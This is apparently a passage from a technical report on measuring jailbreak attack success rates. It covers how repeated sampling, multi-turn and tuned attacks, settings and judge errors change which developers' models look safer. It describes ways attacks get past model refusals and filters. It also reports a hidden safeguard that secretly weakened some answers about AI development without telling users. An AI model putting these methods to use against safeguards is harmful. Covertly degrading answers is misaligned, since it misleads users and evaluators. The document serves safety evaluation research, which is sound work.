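In a hypothetical example, the classifiers divert 90 out of 100 attacks to the substitute, which complies with 9. Fable 5 answers the other 10 and complies with 1. The service has an attack success rate of 10%, but nine of the ten successes come from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous. Users can also turn the switching off, and Anthropic explains that a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The same 100 attacks would then have a success rate of 1%, with the same weights and classifiers.

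Evaluators can cause the same problem with their own software. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advises programmers to automatically retry blocked requests on Sonnet 4, which has different safeguards. An evaluator who followed this advice would report results from two target systems as if they came from one.

Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's original safeguards deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic, without telling the user. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* says that Anthropic later promised to make the safeguard visible and send those requests to Opus 4.8. While the safeguard was hidden, an evaluator could have mistaken a weakened answer for a lack of ability.

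One model name can also refer to two sets of weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users, while users of Codex, its coding tool, stayed on the July version.

### Interfaces and open weights

Some interface features weaken a layer of protection by giving the user more control than an ordinary chat window does. Li and colleagues point to two, prefilled replies and the option to submit plain text for the model to continue instead of a conversation. They found one or both in services for Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models. These features mainly undermine the model's own refusals, so offering them is less risky for a developer with a good output filter. The same jailbreak could get different results on two equally well-trained models because only one developer offers such a feature.

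If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring. Only the safeguards built into the weights remain, and the user can change those too with further training.

Developers can also remove safeguards for selected testers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biology filters so that the nonprofit could measure the model's knowledge. Results from such tests describe a system that the public cannot use.

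### The cost to harmless requests

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the rate of wrongful refusals at the same setting, because a service that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, and raising it does the reverse. In Young's study, the guard models from the LlamaGuard family accepted 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

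The harmless requests should come from the same subject as the attacks, because a low overall refusal rate can hide a high one in that subject. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system refused 0.05% of all traffic. If biology made up 1% of that traffic and all of the refusals fell there, the system would be refusing 5% of biology requests. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

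Few services do well at both refusing hazardous tasks and completing routine ones. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 was the only system to score above 50% on both halves of a biology test that measured these two abilities.

The trade-off affects FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries. On August 7, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier that sends about 85% fewer biology requests to the substitute model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research with both peaceful and military uses. But FAR.AI measured its zero for biology with the older, broader classifier, and the newer one would need its own test.

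## How attempts, settings and attack choice change the ranking

An evaluator who tries each request a hundred times is estimating a different quantity from one who tries it once. The same is true of evaluators who use different settings or attacks. These choices affect the attack success rate and can also change which developer's model looks safer.

### One try or many

Chance alone can determine whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt 19.4% of the time at temperature 1, and 7.8% of the time even at temperature 0, the least random setting. Testing each prompt only once put 7.6% of them in the wrong category.

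Suppose a jailbreak has the same probability $p$ of working on a request each time, and the tries are independent. Each try fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each try has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. The one-shot rate is the average of $p$ over the requests in a test, and the best-of-$K$ rate is the average of $1-(1-p)^K$ over the same requests.

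The one-shot rate describes the risk from someone who copies a known jailbreak and gives up if it fails. The best-of-$K$ rate describes the risk from someone who can keep trying and recognise a correct answer. A novice may not be able to tell which of 100 replies contains working instructions, so the best-of-100 rate can overstate what novices could achieve. The formula also fails if the service becomes stricter with an account after several suspicious requests, because the tries are no longer independent.

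### How more attempts can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, model A complies with each harmful request in 2% of attempts. Model B complies in half of attempts for a tenth of the requests and never complies with the rest.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Model A looks safer for up to five tries, and model B looks safer from the sixth onward. The attack success rate on B can never exceed 10%, because nine tenths of the requests never work on it, while the rate on A approaches 100% as the number of tries increases.

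The one-shot rate alone can't predict this, because the result also depends on how the probability of success varies between requests. If a third model complied with each request 5% of the time, it would have the same one-shot rate as B but a best-of-100 rate of over 99%.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar reversal between two real models. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. When each model gave only its most likely reply, both failed on 1.6% of requests. With repeated random sampling, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 replies per request. After 10,000 replies, Llama had failed on 74.0% of requests and Qwen on 63.9%. Microsoft's Phi-4 started at a similar 1.0% but reached only 27.1%.

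The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would count about 63% of requests as failures after 10,000 replies each, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. A small difference in how often the judge misread each model's replies could explain some of the 10-point gap.

Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, while 500 ordinary replies would usually contain no harmful ones. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside evaluators can't use it on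 most commercial services.

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes a related measure for open models, which maps a reply's possible continuations as a tree and calculates the probability of reaching a harmful one. Two models with the same attack success rate can differ on this measure, because a refusal in one sample does not rule out a high probability of harmful replies.

### Published comparisons with unequal attempts

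Some published comparisons set one attack's best-of-$K$ rate against another's one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that reported success rates on Meta's Llama 2 13B of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study drew 392 replies to each request for its own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. It drew a single reply to each request for the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison does not show which attack is better.

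Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate increased with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes nearly cancelled out in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate rose because a small chance per try becomes a much larger one over 49 tries.

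They also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks did better than asking repeatedly. Sending Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests 50 times each at a very high temperature gave a success rate of 83%. A large earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model, also with about 50 tries, and under 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Llama 2 is old, and current services would probably resist simple repetition much better, but any model's best-of-$K$ rate can be far above its one-shot rate.

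Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in 2026 at an ordinary sampling temperature. Llama 2 7B complied with none of 50 plain requests when each was asked once, but with half of them when each was asked 100 times, according to a language-model judge. The researchers also read the replies informally and put the second figure at about 42%.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks on another small model, Vicuna-7B. The first attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, and the second succeeded on 32% with one reply per request. When the team allowed both attacks at most five replies, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The team also reduced the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the reversal.

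### How success grows with more attempts

For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the average of that chance over many requests can shrink much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to requests with very low success rates. Easy requests succeed early, so the remaining failures are mostly on hard ones.

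Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this idea to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They assumed that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $F_n$ is the share of requests that have not succeeded after $n$ tries, then for large numbers of tries

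$$F_K \approx F_n\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is smaller when more requests have success probabilities close to zero. For example, if 40% of requests still fail after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 16% should still fail after 1,000, so the best-of-$K$ rate would rise from 60% to about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's measured success rate as its true one, was off by 12.0 points. It underestimates rare successes. If a request has a 0.1% chance of success per try, 100 tries will probably produce no successes, so the simpler method estimates its chance as zero. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is actually about 63%.

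Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no fixed exponent fits over a long range of tries. In tests of open models, the failure rate fell faster and faster as attempts increased. A statistical model fitted to the first 100 tries predicted the share of requests still unsuccessful at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and 1.9 on another. The difference matters less for evaluators who only need to extrapolate a few hundred tries.

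Biroli's analysis also generalizes this reversal. It assigns each request a barrier, the negative logarithm of its success probability. If two models have the same average barrier, the one whose barriers vary more is easier to jailbreak with few attempts but harder with many, because its easiest requests succeed quickly and its hardest may still fail after thousands of attempts. Under stricter definitions of harm, up to 43 of 400 requests had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts.

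*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that most of the increase came early and concluded that a moderate number of replies is often enough. A moderate number may be enough to find one model's common failures, but it would not have revealed the reversal between Llama and Qwen, which appeared only after about 1,000 replies per request.

### One attack, many versions

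A named attack usually comes in versions that differ in wording, number of examples or conversation length. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 versions of one attack on the same 100 harmful requests. The last column shows the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded.

| Model | Best version | Average version | Any version |
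|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the size of the gap varies. Mistral's rate is about six times Llama's for the average version, five times for the best and just over twice for any version. An evaluator could therefore describe the difference between the two developers as large or moderate using the same data.

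The last column is also a kind of best-of-36 rate, so some requests may have succeeded because the team tried them 36 times, not because the versions differed. Sending the best version 36 times would show how much using different versions helped.

Qwen was easier to jailbreak than Mistral with Maple and colleagues' second attack, the reverse of the result with the first, although the requests and the judge were the same. The second attack's best version succeeded on 75% of requests against Qwen and 69% against Mistral, and the averages over nine versions were 52% and 40%. The 6-point difference between the best results, on 100 requests, could be due to chance, but Mistral's 29-point lead with the first attack clearly did not carry over.

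An attack's results also vary by chance, because many attacks generate their prompts at random and produce different ones on each run. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, found that changing only the random seed moved the ASR by up to 20 percentage points in most of their tests. Their final test set had only ten requests, so 20 points is two requests, and a larger set would probably show less variation.

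### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

In a single-turn test, the evaluator sends one message and judges the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can continue the conversation and adapt to the model's replies. Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 commercial models both ways in *Proprietary Problems*. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of other companies' models. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

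| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed about 12 times as often as GPT-5.4 in the single-turn test but a third as often in the multi-turn test. Each model faced more than 450 multi-turn attacks, so sampling noise can't explain such a large change.

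Extra attempts might explain some of the increases. If every single-turn prompt had a 2.7% chance of working on GPT-5.4, about ten independent tries would reach its multi-turn rate. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that multi-turn attacks may do better simply because they involve a larger search. But extra attempts can't lower a success rate, so the Nova models' lower multi-turn rates must have another cause.

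Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests rank models differently, and one possible cause is the choice of requests. Single-turn attacks were most successful on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn categories included murder and bomb threats. A model that permits profanity but refuses to discuss bombs would look much worse in the single-turn test. The results don't show how much of the difference in rankings comes from the number of turns.

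*MultiBreak* (2026) made a closer comparison by using the same harmful goals in single-turn and multi-turn attacks and giving each attack one try. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, but the single-turn prompts all came from one attack method, and a stronger method might have narrowed the gap.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that the format matters. It tested identical content sent either in one message or over several turns, and a model that resisted one format did not necessarily resist the other. The models are old, but using identical content avoids the problem of comparing different requests.

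### Reasoning, temperature and other settings

In Cisco's test, turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok was easier to jailbreak than Google's Gemini 3 Pro when Grok's reasoning was off, but much harder when it was on. In the single-turn test, Gemini was harder to jailbreak than Grok with either setting.

Earlier tests of open models found that reasoning made some of them easier to jailbreak, so this result does not mean that reasoning always helps. Turning reasoning off for every model would treat them alike but could still change their ranking. Testing each model at its default setting would cover what most customers use, and testing several reasoning levels would show how much the ranking depends on the setting.

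The effect of temperature depends on what the evaluator measures. Monteuuis and colleagues found that raising the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the attack success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and did not change the attacks' ranking. They concluded that researchers need not report temperature. That advice seems wrong for best-of-$K$ rates, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that these rose with temperature while the one-shot rate barely moved.

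Temperature might also affect some developers' models more than others. Biroli's analysis divides a model's resistance into a part that weakens as temperature rises and a part that does not. Nearly all of the resistance of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was in the first part, while most of the resistance of Google's Gemma-2-9B was in the second. If this is right, raising the temperature would make Llama less resistant relative to Gemma.

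The limit on reply length can also affect the measured ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ASR fell as models wrote longer replies. They suspect the judge made more mistakes on long replies, because extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. If so, giving one developer's model a shorter limit would make it look less safe. A very short limit could do the opposite by cutting off a reply before the harmful details.

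Cisco's results do not cover products with their own system prompts and content filters. A developer that puts some of its safety instructions in the system prompt, as xAI says it has done for Grok, could look worse in a test that omits them. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research in which the system prompt and the template that formats a conversation for the model substantially affected measured attack success.

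### Attacks tuned on one developer's model

Many attacks are made by a program that tries changes to a prompt and keeps those that work best on a particular model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between direct attacks, which are used on the model they were developed on, and transfer attacks, which were developed on a different one. Attacks tuned on developer A's model are direct attacks on that model but transfer attacks on developer B's, so they tend to make A's model look worse.

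The experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how large this bias might be. Their first attack came from a model trained to defeat Meta's Llama 3 8B. The second made random changes to the text and was not tuned on either model. The third used a model trained to rewrite requests in many different ways. The table shows success rates with 1,000 tries per request.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) |
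|---|---|---|
| Tuned on Llama 3 8B | 100% | 75% |
| Random text changes | 98% | 93% |
| Trained rewriting model | 99% | 100% |

OpenAI's model looks 25 points safer than Llama under the first attack, which is tuned. The difference falls to 5 points under the second attack and slightly reverses under the third. With a second judge, OpenAI's model still looks 27 points safer under the tuned attack, but it does slightly worse than Llama against random changes and about 6 points worse against rewriting.

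The attack's training probably explains the 25-point gap, but GPT-4.1-mini might just be good at resisting that type of attack. Training a similar attack on GPT-4.1-mini and sending it to both models would test this. Apart from the tuned attack's rate on GPT-4.1-mini, all of the rates are so close to 100% that they could hide differences that fewer tries would show.

The tuned attack, trained on Llama 3, also worked on Llama 3.1, so this kind of bias can extend to a company's later models. It may also lower the ranking of developers who release their weights. Some searches for attack prompts need access to the weights, so researchers can run them only on open models, and the resulting prompts may work best on models from the same companies.

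Choosing attacks by their results on one model can create a similar bias, even if the evaluator tunes nothing. Suppose 1,000 attacks would each succeed on 20% of requests against both developers' models. The evaluator tries every attack on 25 requests against developer A's model and keeps the ten best. Those ten will probably have succeeded on 40% or more of the requests by luck. If the evaluator reports that figure for A and runs the ten attacks only once on B, A will look about twice as easy to jailbreak as B. Testing both models on new requests removes this error.

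Testing with new requests does not remove the bias if the chosen attacks really work better on A. The evaluator could search for attacks separately on each model with the same budget, which would measure how well each model resists an attacker who targets it. The evaluator could instead develop all the attacks on a third company's model, which would measure how well each model resists attacks developed elsewhere. Both comparisons are fair, but they can produce different rankings because a model might resist almost every attack developed elsewhere and still fail quickly against an attacker who targets it.

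### What fixed attack sets leave out

A fixed set of prompts is easy to run, and other evaluators can reuse it exactly. But it contains only attacks that its creators thought of or found. Conley and Chang say their collection may include too many attacks that are easy to write as prompts, and too few that involve long tasks, tools or a lot of background information. A developer that had concentrated on protecting its model during long tasks would get little credit for that work.

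The choice of prompts can also favour some models. Cisco's collection deliberately includes prompts with high success rates. If the team measured those rates on certain companies' models, the collection would work better against those models than against others.

A fixed set of prompts also leaves out adaptive attacks. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a harmful request, without trying to disguise it, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A model that reliably refuses every prompt in a fixed set may therefore be much more likely to answer slightly reworded versions.

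## What counts as success, and how judges err

An attack success rate depends on which requests the evaluator treats as harmful and which replies the judge counts as successes, and evaluators differ on both. Judges also make mistakes, and can make more of them on one developer's model than on another's.

### Requests that break no policy

One well-known test list has 160 requests in 16 categories, based on the usage policies of five large companies. Its creators reported that, even with no jailbreak and a single try, 31% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate was 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

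In the political category, only one request in ten was a clear violation. Most of the others asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving the details it would need. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation and answered several of the others with generic advice or a question about what the user wanted. A judge that counts everything except a refusal as a success would wrongly give Llama 3 a poor score in this category.

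Harmless requests in a test set can also give equally safe models different attack success rates. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless, and two models each answer 7 of the 70 harmful ones. If model A answers all the harmless requests and model B refuses half of them, A's attack success rate is 37% and B's is 22%.

FAR.AI took more care with its list. Two outside experts rated each request in the half that asks for technical details on whether it made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether someone could reword it to sound innocent without changing its content. Timm and colleagues revised the requests that fell short. The experts agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses. However, the tested models refused nearly all of these requests without a jailbreak.

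### No refusal, relevant help or correct help

The loosest definition of success counts any reply that is not a refusal. A program can apply it by searching replies for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry".

A stricter definition requires specific help with the request. StrongREJECT, a public scoring method that other evaluators have adapted, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and how specific ($s$) and convincing ($c$) it is on scales from 1 to 5. The score is

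$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A reply that scores 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets 0.625, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5, even if the reply is wrong.

FAR.AI's three-part judge is of this second kind. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and a reply counts as a success if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 on both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on expected harmful content. The team based the expected content on replies from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a correct answer that used a different method might score too low.

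The strictest definition of success requires the model's help to be correct and usable. Applying it to weapons questions takes expert knowledge, and FAR.AI did not directly assess accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much an attack's measured success rate depends on the definition of success. They tested eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results with three judges. For attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4 (2.7%). When the researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, 31 had simply translated the request back into English.

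The third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, counted 94 of the same 150 cases as successes. But for an attack that uses a fictional story, it counted none of the 150 cases, while the StrongREJECT judge counted 56. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so no single adjustment would convert one's results into the other's.

Averaging their results over the eight attacks gives a rate for each model:

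| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

The models rank in the same order under all three judges, even though the translation attacks fell from first among the eight to last. The gap between models is less stable, with Vicuna's rate about 1.9 times Llama's under the first two judges and 4.7 times under the third. Models with closer rates could easily switch order under a different judge.

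### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A model might comply with a jailbreak and still give a worse answer than it normally would. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as

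$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}},$$

and left refusals out of the jailbroken accuracy. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right and gets 60% right when jailbroken has a tax of one third.

Attacks that were about equally good at getting past refusals differed greatly in how much they reduced the model's accuracy. Those that rewrote the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while one that put many examples in the prompt reduced it very little. A judge that checked only for refusals would have rated these attacks about the same.

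Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic then tested whether the tax persists on stronger models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), they ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7% on average, and only 2% under the strongest automated attack. The loss was larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions that mainly tested knowledge.

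The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, since Nikolić and colleagues also found attacks that barely reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues have the better evidence on capability because they ran the same jailbreaks on weaker and stronger models. But their figures may understate the loss for a real attacker. They scored each jailbreak by the most accurate of ten prompting strategies, which someone without the answers could not easily identify. In a preliminary test on a longer, agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40%.

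The tax matters for comparisons because it is larger on weaker models. If jailbreaks got past the refusals of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 equally often, a judge that counted only correct answers would show a bigger gap between the two models than a judge that counted non-refusals. A developer's model could therefore look safer partly because it is less capable.

Timm and colleagues cite the newer study to argue that checking accuracy would not change their ranking. That seems right for the top-ranked models, because stricter scoring cannot lower a count of zero. It could lower the counts for Grok and Gemini, but both models are capable, and the gap would close only if most of their answers were useless.

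### How judge errors change a success rate

Once the evaluator has defined success, the judge still has to apply the definition correctly. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it counts as successes.

A share $\alpha$ of replies are real successes, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, are failures, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. The expected attack success rate is therefore

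$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

The formula explains the earlier example of two equally safe systems with different measured rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

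For system A, the calculation is $0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$. An evaluator who reported only the judge's accuracy would miss the problem.

Solving the formula for $\alpha$ gives a correction:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

This is $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16) = 0.5$ for system A and $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30) = 0.5$ for system B. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends making this correction and estimating TPR and FPR from a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that people have labelled. The margin of error then also has to include the uncertainty in those estimates.

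The correction fails if the evaluator assumes the judge errs at the same rates on every model. Averaging the judge's rates on the two systems gives a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. With those values, the corrected rates are 38% for A and 62% for B, so the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real comparison that went wrong in this way. It compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so the result looked statistically convincing even though it had the wrong sign. The questions were not about jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic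 applies to jailbreak comparisons.

### Why the correction is unstable near zero

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it is unstable when that difference is small. If the difference is 0.1, a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate. The variance grows with the inverse square of the difference. In Fiedler's biology test, the difference was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval for the gap between the models ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

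Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. It starts with the rate that people found in a labelled sample of that model's replies, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest, giving those verdicts little weight if the judge is poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5.

A low measured success rate is a separate problem, even with a good judge, because it could consist entirely of false positives. Suppose the judge counts 3% of a model's replies as successes. People check 100 failed replies and find that the judge counted 2 as successes, so the estimated FPR is 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 7.0%. If the TPR is 76%, the corrected success rate is 1.4%. But an FPR at the low end of the interval would make it 3.2%, and one at the high end would make it −5.8%, which is impossible.

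### Judges that treat models differently

Several studies have found that judges' errors depend on which model wrote the reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. Half the replies were harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to plain requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The differences between models also changed with the attack, so a judge's accuracy would need to be measured for each combination of model and attack.

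These figures probably understate a judge's usual accuracy. To save effort, the researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. People judged only 1,437 of these 6,642 replies to be harmful. Many of the false alarms came from attacks that make thousands of tries and stop at the first apparent success. One such attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

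Style is one likely reason for the differences. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of replies could raise a judge's miss rate for harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier experiment in which starting a reply with an apology shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Jailbreaks could therefore have a lower measured success rate on a model trained to apologise or add warnings, even if its replies contain the same harmful content.

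Newer judges also disagree about particular models. *MultiBreak* reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave to a DeepSeek model and a Qwen3 model. Agreement between people and a GPT judge was especially low for these two families.

Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a rule-based judge gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

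Some judges agree much more closely. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade about 3,150 replies from a Llama 3 model in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled 417 unsafe and Claude labelled 478, a difference of less than 2 percentage points. All the replies came from one model, though, so the result does not show whether the judges would treat another developer's model the same way.

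Totals can also hide disagreement about individual replies. Biroli scored the same 12 million replies from one Qwen model with two judges, which counted 4.4% and 0.3% of them as successes. Only 0.12% were successes according to both judges, so the looser judge rejected more than half of the replies that the stricter one accepted. Judges can be wrong even when they agree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous but people disagreed with them.

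Rewriting the judge's instructions does not reliably solve the problem. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that changing only the prompt can change the reported rate of harmful replies. But when Alloula, Licini and colleagues gave 13 judges definitions of safety that differed from the judges' own, the verdicts mostly stayed the same (*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026). An evaluator who instructs a judge to apply a particular developer's policy therefore has to check that the judge does so.

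### FAR.AI's check of its judge

FAR.AI tested its judge on 600 replies that members of its red team had labelled. The labellers counted a reply as a success only if it gave specific, relevant help in enough detail for an expert to check. Two people independently labelled a fifth of the replies and generally agreed (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80).

The sample contained 400 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chosen to include many apparent jailbreak successes. The other 200 were random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on which jailbreaks rarely succeeded.

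| Model | Real successes | Missed by the judge | Failures | Wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 161 | 37 (23.0%) | 67 | 2 (3.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 21 (24.7%) | 87 | 4 (4.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | unknown | 100 | 2 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | unknown | 100 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 246 | 58 (23.6%) | 354 | 8 (2.3%) |

The judge missed 33% of real successes in biology and 11% in cyber, so it understated the danger more in biology.

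These results come after reviewers relabelled the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller had disagreed. The reviewers saw neither verdict. They sided with the judge on 18 replies, which lowered the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%. The team did not review the replies on which the judge and the labeller had agreed, so this step could remove errors from the count but not add any.

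The review mattered most for GPT-5.5. The first labellers had counted five of its 100 replies as successes, and the judge had missed all five, a miss rate of 100%. The reviewers decided that none of the five was a success, which left no successes from which to calculate a miss rate.

### Whether judge error could explain the gaps

The judge's errors probably explain little of the gap between Grok and Gemini. If attacks really worked half the time on both models, the expected measured rate would be 40% for each, given the error rates in the table. But those error rates are uncertain, and if all four were at the ends of their 95% intervals that favour Gemini, its measured rate would be 13 points lower than Grok's. The team also checked the judge on Grok 4.3, but the leaderboard ranks Grok 4.5.

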